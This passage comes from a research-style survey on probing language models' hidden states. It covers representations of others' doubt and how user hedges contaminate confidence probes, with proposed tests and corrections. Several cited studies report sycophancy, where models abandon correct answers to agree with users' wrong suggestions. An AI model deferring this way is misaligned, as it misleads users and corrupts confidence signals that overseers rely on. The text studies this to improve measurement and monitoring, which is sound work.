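"I consider it probable that the bridge is closed, and Mary considers it probable."

The model's input also contains the road authority's closure notice, so Mary's opinion should make little difference to the model's own estimate. The researcher shifts the supposed Mary-specific part towards doubt, by r_M⊗(d − c) times a chosen strength, and asks four questions in separate runs:

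- How likely does Mary think it is that the bridge is closed?
- How likely does the speaker think it is that the bridge is closed?
- How likely is it that the bridge is closed?
- How likely is it that Paris is the capital of France?

The third question measures how sure the model is of p, and the fourth is a control.

| What the changed part carries | Mary | Speaker | Model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
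| Mary's doubt | lower | same | same | same |
| The doubt of everyone mentioned | lower | lower | same | same |
| One blended estimate of whether p is true | lower | lower | lower | same |
| How doubtful any answer sounds | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Nothing that the model uses | same | same | same | same |

Steering with Ji and colleagues' direction for expressed doubt would presumably produce the fourth pattern, but they didn't ask about other people's attitudes. The test should also be repeated without the closure notice. A lower answer to the third question would then be reasonable, since Mary's doubt is some evidence that the bridge is open. With the notice, a lower answer would suggest that the change had directly affected the model's own estimate.

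A second test uses the swapped-holder pair and exchanges parts of the hidden states. Each hypothesis predicts a different result:

- **Plain sum:** Copying the hidden state at the full stop from one sentence to the other changes nothing, because the two vectors are equal.
- **Tensor product code at the full stop:** Copying the same state makes Mary certain and the speaker doubtful, if that is where the model gets its answer.
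- **Binding identifiers:** Changing the full stop has little effect, but exchanging the identifiers at the two adjectives exchanges the two people's degrees of doubt. Exchanging the identifiers at "I" and "Mary" as well restores the original answers.

In the last two cases, the model's estimate of whether the bridge is closed should stay the same. The probability it gives to its answer about Mary could also stay high, whether that answer is that she has doubts or that she is certain.

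The experiment with the drinks suggests a third test, which separates a reference to a degree from the degree itself:

- Original: "I consider it certain that the bridge is closed, and Mary considers it doubtful. As for Mary, she considers it"
- Source: "Mary considers it possible that the bridge is closed, and I consider it probable. As for Mary, she considers it"

The original should continue with "doubtful" and the source with "possible". Suppose the researcher copies the hidden state at the final "it" from the source into the original. If that state contains the degree, the answer becomes "possible". If the state contains only a reference to the first person's attitude, the answer becomes "certain", which is wrong for both texts.

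**Choosing the direction and the layer.** If changing a model's hidden states has no effect, the researcher may only have chosen the wrong direction or layer. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied whether people who share their work want praise or criticism. In Qwen2.5 3B, a probe at layer 24 identified which they wanted perfectly, but adding the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at that layer didn't improve the model's replies. Adding a probe's weight vector at layer 30 raised the share of replies without unwanted criticism from 65% to 98%. Kwon changed both the direction and the layer, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. A test for doubt should try both kinds of direction at every layer, choose the best combination on one set of propositions and report its result on another.

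A positive result can also mislead, because a search for the part of the hidden state that changes the answer about Mary may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues therefore also ran the model on unaltered text with the parts they had found removed, to check that it used them. For doubt, removing the Mary-specific part should make the model worse at reporting her degree of doubt but not the speaker's, and removing random directions of the same size should affect neither.

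## How hedging in a prompt affects probes of a model's own confidence

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Peru and adds, "I think it is Lima, but I'm not sure." The doubt is the user's, but a probe for the model's confidence in its own answer reads hidden states that also reflect the user's words. The suggestion is evidence about the answer, so it may properly change the model's answer and its confidence, and the probe's reading with them. A change in the reading is contamination only if it occurs merely because the prompt contains a hedge, while the model gives the same answers with the same probabilities as before.

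A hedged suggestion can be a good reason for more confidence. In an invented example, a weak model gives Lima a probability of 0.60, and users are twice as likely to say "I think it is Lima, but I'm not sure" when Lima is right as when it is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 0.60/0.40 by 2, which raises the probability to 0.75. If users are six times as likely to suggest Lima confidently when it is right, a confident suggestion raises the probability to 0.90. The hedged suggestion should increase the model's confidence, though by less than the confident one. If a probe's reading drops after the hedged suggestion, it has moved in the wrong direction. *BASIL* (2025) also treats a user's belief as evidence, so it adds a normative measure of the belief's effect to a descriptive one, which records only how much the model's probabilities change.

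### Hedges at the start of the answer

The early evidence concerns models' answers rather than probes. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) followed trivia questions with 50 expressions that convey certainty or doubt or cite a source, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and had a model complete the sentence. The hedge came after the label "A:", so it expresses the uncertainty of whoever is answering, not of the person asking. None of the expressions named an answer, so none gave the model evidence for a particular answer.

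They still had large effects on GPT-3. These are some of the results on 200 questions from TriviaQA:

| Start of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Online says it's..." | 66 |
| nothing added | 63 |
| "I would need to double check but maybe it's..." | 56 |
| "I'm certain it's..." | 42 |

On questions about capital cities, adding "We realize it's..." to the prompt reduced accuracy to 14%, while many other expressions left it at 100%. Across four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 47% after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty, largely because it was so low after factive verbs such as "realize". In GPT-3, accuracy was 7.6 percentage points higher with hedges than with emphatic expressions such as "I'm certain". In GPT-4, a stronger model, the difference was only 2.9 points.

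Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models imitate how people use these expressions online. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, "I'm sure" and "It must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occurred 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. A hedge may therefore make the next words more likely to resemble a real answer. When prompts used percentages, accuracy usually peaked at 70% to 90% claimed certainty and fell at 100%, perhaps because people often write "100%" in phrases like "I'm not 100% sure".

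A hedge that carries no evidence can still change the model's answers, so a researcher has to measure the chance of a correct answer again after adding one. After expressions of doubt, GPT-3 also spread its probability more evenly over the candidates below its first choice. A probe trained to predict the entropy of the answers should therefore show slightly more uncertainty, even though accuracy was higher.

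### Users who say they are 20% or 80% sure

In real conversations, the user is usually the one hedging, and does so while suggesting an answer. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, varied how sure the user claimed to be. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.) The user suggested an answer and either gave no confidence level, said "I am about 20% sure I am correct", or said the same with 80%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three models lost on difficult questions when every suggestion was wrong.

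| Model | No stated confidence | 80% sure | 20% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 6.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.7 | 20.3 | 17.5 |

The models took the user's confidence into account, but only a little. When there are ten possible answers, 20% confidence in one is weak support for it. In a yes/no forecast, such as whether a negotiation will end in a deal, 20% confidence in "yes" is a reason to answer "no". Yet in a forecasting task, wrong suggestions at 20% confidence still lowered four models' scores by 17 to 48 points, and two of the four did no better than when the user stated no confidence.

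Sicilia and colleagues also tested whether estimates of the model's confidence remained accurate. They derived these estimates from the probabilities of the answer's tokens or from the model's own statement of its confidence, and scored them with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (P̂ − y)²

P̂ is the estimated chance that the answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The forecasting task first used simulated users who were calibrated, meaning they were right 20% of the time when they said they were 20% sure and 80% of the time when they said 80%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Brier score worsened by 0.7 to 1.9 points after low-confidence suggestions and improved by 0.9 to 1.0 points after high-confidence ones. When users were right half the time regardless of their stated confidence, the score changed by at most 0.6 points.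 Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how often the suggestions were right, not from the words "20% sure".

A Brier score can also improve without the model's confidence becoming more informative. An estimate that always equals the average accuracy μ has a Brier score of μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 if the model is right half the time but 0.09 if wrong suggestions reduce its accuracy to 10%. This may partly explain why the scores in the forecasting task improved most when the suggestions were all right or all wrong.

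### Later evidence on user confidence and irrelevant cues

More recent models also respond to how sure the user sounds. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models about 42,600 factual questions and worded a right or wrong suggested answer in 21 ways. "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive wording, whether X was right or wrong. This is reasonable, since a user who says it is hardly recommending X.

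The most persuasive version attributed the opinion to both the user and the model: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording reduced accuracy from 57% to 28%. Seo and colleagues caution that it may also change the task. If the question is about what "we" think, the prompt makes X the correct answer, and a model can be confident in that answer without believing X is true.

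They also measured the average log probability of the tokens in the model's answer. On the hardest questions, a right suggestion raised it by 0.076 and a wrong one by 0.062, making each token about 8% and 6% more probable on average. On the easiest questions, it barely changed. A wrong suggestion can therefore make a model more confident in its answer and less likely to be right. If a probe's reading rises then, the probe may be correctly tracking the model's answer probabilities, and the error may be in how the model responds to the suggestion. These figures average over all 21 versions, so they don't isolate the effect of a hedge.

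The best evidence of contamination comes from confidence that models state in words or numbers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 models' ratings of their confidence in their answers, from 0 to 10, with the probabilities the models assigned to those answers. Criticism, approval and even irrelevant text in the prompt raised the ratings and made them less closely related to the answer probabilities. Instructing the models to report their internal probabilities did not significantly help. Irrelevant text contains no evidence about the answer, so its effect is close to the contamination a probe might suffer. But the added texts weren't hedges, they raised confidence instead of lowering it, and the study did not test a probe on hidden states.

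The apparent source of an answer can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that a model's confidence was higher, and less well calibrated, when an answer was attributed to the model itself than when it was attributed to the user. Sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern. Changing the attribution doesn't change whether an answer is right, so the higher confidence is unjustified.

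When a model reasons in writing, probing it at the end of the prompt may be too early to detect the user's influence. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would end up agreeing with the user. The probes were right only 55% to 68% of the time at the last token of the prompt, and their accuracy was 8 to 18 percentage points higher at key sentences in the model's written reasoning. They outperformed text-only classifiers by 15.2 points for one Llama model but trailed them by 8.7 points for Falcon-H1R. So even a probe that predicts sycophancy well may add nothing to what can be predicted from the text alone.

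### Measuring contamination as a residual

To measure contamination, a researcher has to split a change in the probe's reading into the part that the model's answers explain and the part they don't. Let q be the chance that the model answers correctly, which the researcher can estimate by sampling several answers and taking the fraction that are correct. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), for instance, uses 20 answers per question. Let R be the probe's reading at the last token before the answer.

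1. Measure q and R for many questions without hedges, and fit a curve R = g(q).
2. Add a hedge to each prompt, then measure q and R again.
3. Compute the residual, R − g(q), for each hedged prompt.

In an invented example, the fitted curve is the line g(q) = 0.16 + 0.80q. For one question, the chance of a correct answer is 0.80, and the probe's reading is also 0.80, as the line predicts. When the user adds a hedged remark about the weather, the chance stays at 0.80 but the reading falls to 0.62. The residual is 0.62 − 0.80 = −0.18, so the entire fall is contamination.

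Suppose the user instead writes, "I think it is Cusco, but I'm not sure." This wrong suggestion lowers the chance of a correct answer to 0.70, and the reading again falls to 0.62. The line predicts a reading of 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.72, so 0.08 of the 0.18 fall is justified and the other 0.10 is the residual.

Few questions will lie exactly on the line, even without hedges. Subtracting a question's unhedged residual from its hedged one removes this error, as long as the hedge doesn't change it. For example, if readings are always too high for geography questions, that won't look like an effect of the hedge.

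If the true chance is 0.80, estimating q from 20 answers gives a standard error of about 0.09. Averaging over 500 questions reduces the standard error to 0.004, but random errors in the individual estimates also make the fitted line too flat. If the true chances have a variance of 0.04 across questions and sampling adds 0.008, the estimated slope will be 0.04/0.048, or 83%, of the correct slope. The line then predicts too small a fall when a suggestion lowers q, so the researcher counts some of the justified fall as contamination. The researcher can correct the slope or sample more answers.

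A model that answers "Lima" 80% of the time could answer "Cusco" the other 20% of the time or spread that 20% over ten cities. If a hedge changes one pattern into the other, the model's accuracy q stays the same but its answer distribution changes, which may justify a different probe reading. Researchers should therefore compare the full distributions as well as q. For a probe trained on semantic entropy, the entropy of the sampled answers should replace q in the fit.

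### Prompt conditions that separate the explanations

The residual measures how much contamination there is but doesn't identify the cause. To find the cause, the researcher can put different sentences before the same question. Each of the six below has nine words and is followed by "What is the capital of Peru?", so the probe always reads the same final token.

| Condition | Added sentence |
|---|---|
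| User's hedge about the answer | I think it is Lima, but I'm not sure. |
| User's certainty about the answer | I say it is Lima, and I'm very sure. |
| Third party's hedge about the answer | Mary thinks it is Lima, but she's not sure. |
| Irrelevant hedge | I think it will rain, but I'm not sure. |
| Irrelevant certainty | I say it will rain, and I'm very sure. |
| Neutral sentence | It is raining here, and I'm drinking some tea. |

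Because "it" comes before the question, the prompt should make clear what "it" refers to, for example by always including a heading with the question's topic. Half of the suggested answers should be wrong, so that suggesting an answer doesn't reveal whether it is right.

The next table shows what a difference in the average residual would mean.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Neutral sentence and no added sentence | The effect of extra text |
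| Irrelevant hedge and neutral sentence | Hedge words, or doubt about something other than the answer |
| User's hedge and irrelevant hedge | The suggestion, and doubt that concerns the answer |
| User's hedge and user's certainty | The user's doubt about the answer, along with the words that express it |
| User's hedge and Mary's hedge | Whose doubt it is |

Comparing the user's hedge only with the neutral sentence wouldn't separate the effect of the doubt from the effect of mentioning Lima. Comparing each hedge with the matching sentence about certainty avoids this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual is 0.12 lower for the user's hedge than for the user's certainty, and 0.09 lower for the irrelevant hedge than for the irrelevant certainty. Hedging in general then accounts for 0.09, and the remaining 0.03 depends on the doubt being about the answer.

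Comparing the user's hedge with Mary's tests whether the probe distinguishes whose doubt a sentence expresses. If both hedges produce equally large residuals and the irrelevant hedge produces none, the probe is responding to anyone's doubt about the answer. If only the user's hedge produces a residual, the probe is mixing the user's doubt with the model's. Raw readings can't show which is happening, because a model may reasonably trust Mary and the user to different degrees. *BASIL* similarly compares how a user's belief and a third party's affect the model's stated probabilities, and predicts that the user's will have the larger effect.

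### Probes that use the question instead of the model's knowledge

A probe could reach a high AUROC without measuring the model's confidence at all, by recognising which questions are hard. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several such shortcuts:

- **Subject:** If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can do well by recognising the subject.
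- **Question type:** A question with two options is easier to guess than an open one.
- **Incomplete labels:** If the reference answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field is only "physics", other correct answers count as errors, and the probe can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

They also criticise SelfAware, a dataset that tests whether models can recognise unanswerable questions. Its question "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labelled "unanswerable" for every model, however much the model knows about mountains, so a classifier can get it right without any information about the model.

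To quantify the problem, Seo, Lee and Yeo estimate how well a predictor would do with information about the question alone, and subtract this from its full score:

score from the model's own state ≈ full score − score from the question

If a probe scores 0.80 and question features alone score 0.74 (invented numbers), the model's state adds 0.06. The probe may contain more information about the model than that, because the question features and the model's state overlap. For example, a model that knows little history will be unsure about history questions and often wrong about them, so both the topic and the model's uncertainty predict its errors.

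*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Hidden states predicted whether an answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.683, while output probabilities combined with six features of the question reached 0.681. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, which counts as unresolved under the study's own criteria. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty but leaves another shortcut, because the right answer stated its conclusion later than the wrong one in 78% of 237 such pairs.

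A second model provides a more direct test, since it can be given the question but has no access to the first model's confidence. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether another model would answer correctly, using Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. These probes did about as well as probes on the answering model's own hidden states for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for two larger models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B. Given only the question, each predicted the other's correctness about as well as its own.

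Models tend to fail on the same questions. In Ashuach and colleagues' experiments, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal of one model's confidence also predicts the other's success. When the same probes were tested only on questions where the models' results differed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's for facts, and none for mathematics. The advantage for facts appeared from the early to middle layers onwards, which would fit a signal that depends on whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory.

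Other results suggest that probes use more than the wording. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes on trivia questions to predict, before the model began its answer, whether it would be correct. The probes also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, and predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.564) at predicting whether the model would change its answer. Neither result rules out the possibility that probes detect a question's difficulty from its meaning. Such a signal could transfer between datasets and wouldn't show up in word counts.

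Hedges could become a shortcut of this kind. People presumably hedge more when a question is hard, so in training data from real conversations, the user's hedges will predict the model's errors. A probe that learns this will do well on similar conversations but underestimate the model when an unsure user asks an easy question. The irrelevant sentence about rain could also shift the output of a probe that relies on the question's subject, which is why the neutral sentence above is about rain too.

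### Remedies and what they cost

**Training on varied hedges.** The simplest remedy is to include hedged prompts in the training data and label each with the model's actual success under that prompt. If irrelevant hedges occur equally often with right and wrong answers, the probe gains nothing from detecting them. The model must generate new answers for every condition. With 20 samples for each of 500 questions in seven conditions, including one without an added sentence, that comes to 70,000 answers. Hedges about the answer must stay in the data with their real effects on accuracy, or the probe may learn to ignore useful evidence. The probe may still fail on hedges missing from the training data. In Srey and colleagues' experiments, neural-network probes generally transferred worse to other datasets than linear ones, so a larger probe isn't an obvious solution.

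**Removing a hedge direction.** Ji and colleagues' method of subtracting averages can also give a direction r, of length one, from neutral sentences to irrelevant hedges. The corrected hidden state is

h′ = h − (r·h)r

The probe's score then no longer depends on how far h lies along r. If r contains only the effect of the user's wording, the correction is harmless, but the model's own uncertainty may lie partly along the same direction. In an invented two-dimensional case, r = (1, 0) and the probe's weights are (0.6, 0.8). After the correction, the probe uses only the second dimension and loses any information the first held about the model's confidence. Comparing the probe's AUROC on unhedged prompts before and after the correction shows how much this loss matters. Removing one direction also corrects only the average effect of the hedges used to find it.

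**Calibrating by condition.** Another option leaves the probe unchanged and adjusts its output for the type of prompt. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts a confidence signal Z into a probability P̂ by fitting two numbers, α and β:

log(P̂/(1 − P̂)) = αZ + β

Sicilia and colleagues' version, SyRoUP, adds terms for the user's behaviour:

log(P̂/(1 − P̂)) = αZ + γ₁·u + Z(γ₂·u) + β

The vector u has a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the others. The four categories are no suggestion, a suggestion without stated confidence, a low-confidence suggestion and a high-confidence suggestion. For each category, γ₁ shifts the estimate and γ₂ changes how strongly it depends on Z. In the paper, Z is an output probability or stated confidence, but a probe's score would work in the same way. In the invented example where an irrelevant hedge lowers the reading from 0.80 to 0.62, the score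 log(P̂/(1 − P̂)) falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Adding a category for irrelevant hedges, with a shift of 0.90, would bring the score back to 1.39.

In the forecasting task, they measured the improvement with the Brier skill score, the percentage by which an estimate reduces the squared error compared with always predicting the average accuracy:

| Signal | Calibrated users: Platt | Calibrated users: SyRoUP | Other users: Platt | Other users: SyRoUP |
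|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 2.23 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Answer probability, prompt asks for confidence | −0.18 | 1.35 | −0.35 | −0.70 |
| Answer probability, ordinary prompt | −0.55 | 5.01 | −0.14 | 0.19 |

SyRoUP helped when users' stated confidence matched how often they were right, though even then it explained at most 5% of the variation. For other users, it made two of the three signals slightly worse. It also requires knowing which of four categories a prompt belongs to, and real hedges don't fit neatly into them. The fitted shift combines the proper effect of a suggestion with any contamination, so a shift learned from reliable users would be wrong for unreliable ones. Within a category, SyRoUP doesn't change the ranking of the answers as long as its estimate still rises with Z, so it can't repair a probe if the hedges in that category put the probe's readings in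 the wrong order.

A monitor could sample several answers whenever the prompt contains a hedge and the probe's confidence reading is low. If the answers agree, the hedge probably caused the low reading. This check takes several times as much computation for those prompts, and it misses errors that the model makes consistently. It also doesn't help when a wrong suggestion in the prompt has changed the model's answer, because all the samples may then agree with the user.

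**Checking against abstention.** A model's decision whether to answer is another behavioural sign of its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence in the chosen answers. They then asked the same questions with an additional option to abstain, and modelled the decision as

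Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)

To measure difficulty, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options in different orders. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as those of alternative explanations, such as features of the question. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a direction for high confidence to the hidden states made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. However, the researchers computed this direction partly from the probability the model gave to abstaining, so it may include a preference for abstaining as well as confidence.

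For hedged prompts, one could replace confidence in the formula with the probe's reading and add a term for the hedge. If an irrelevant hedge lowers the reading but changes neither the sampled answers nor how often the model abstains, the probe is contaminated. If the model also abstains more, the hedge may have changed a confidence signal that doesn't show up in the sampled answers, or it may have made the model more cautious at the same level of confidence. The first explanation is plausible because the confidence that a model states in a separate run predicted abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues had accounted for its answer probabilities. Abstention alone can't separate the two explanations, because it depends only on whether confidence exceeds the model's threshold. Nor can every model be tested this way. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers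 left it out of their analysis.
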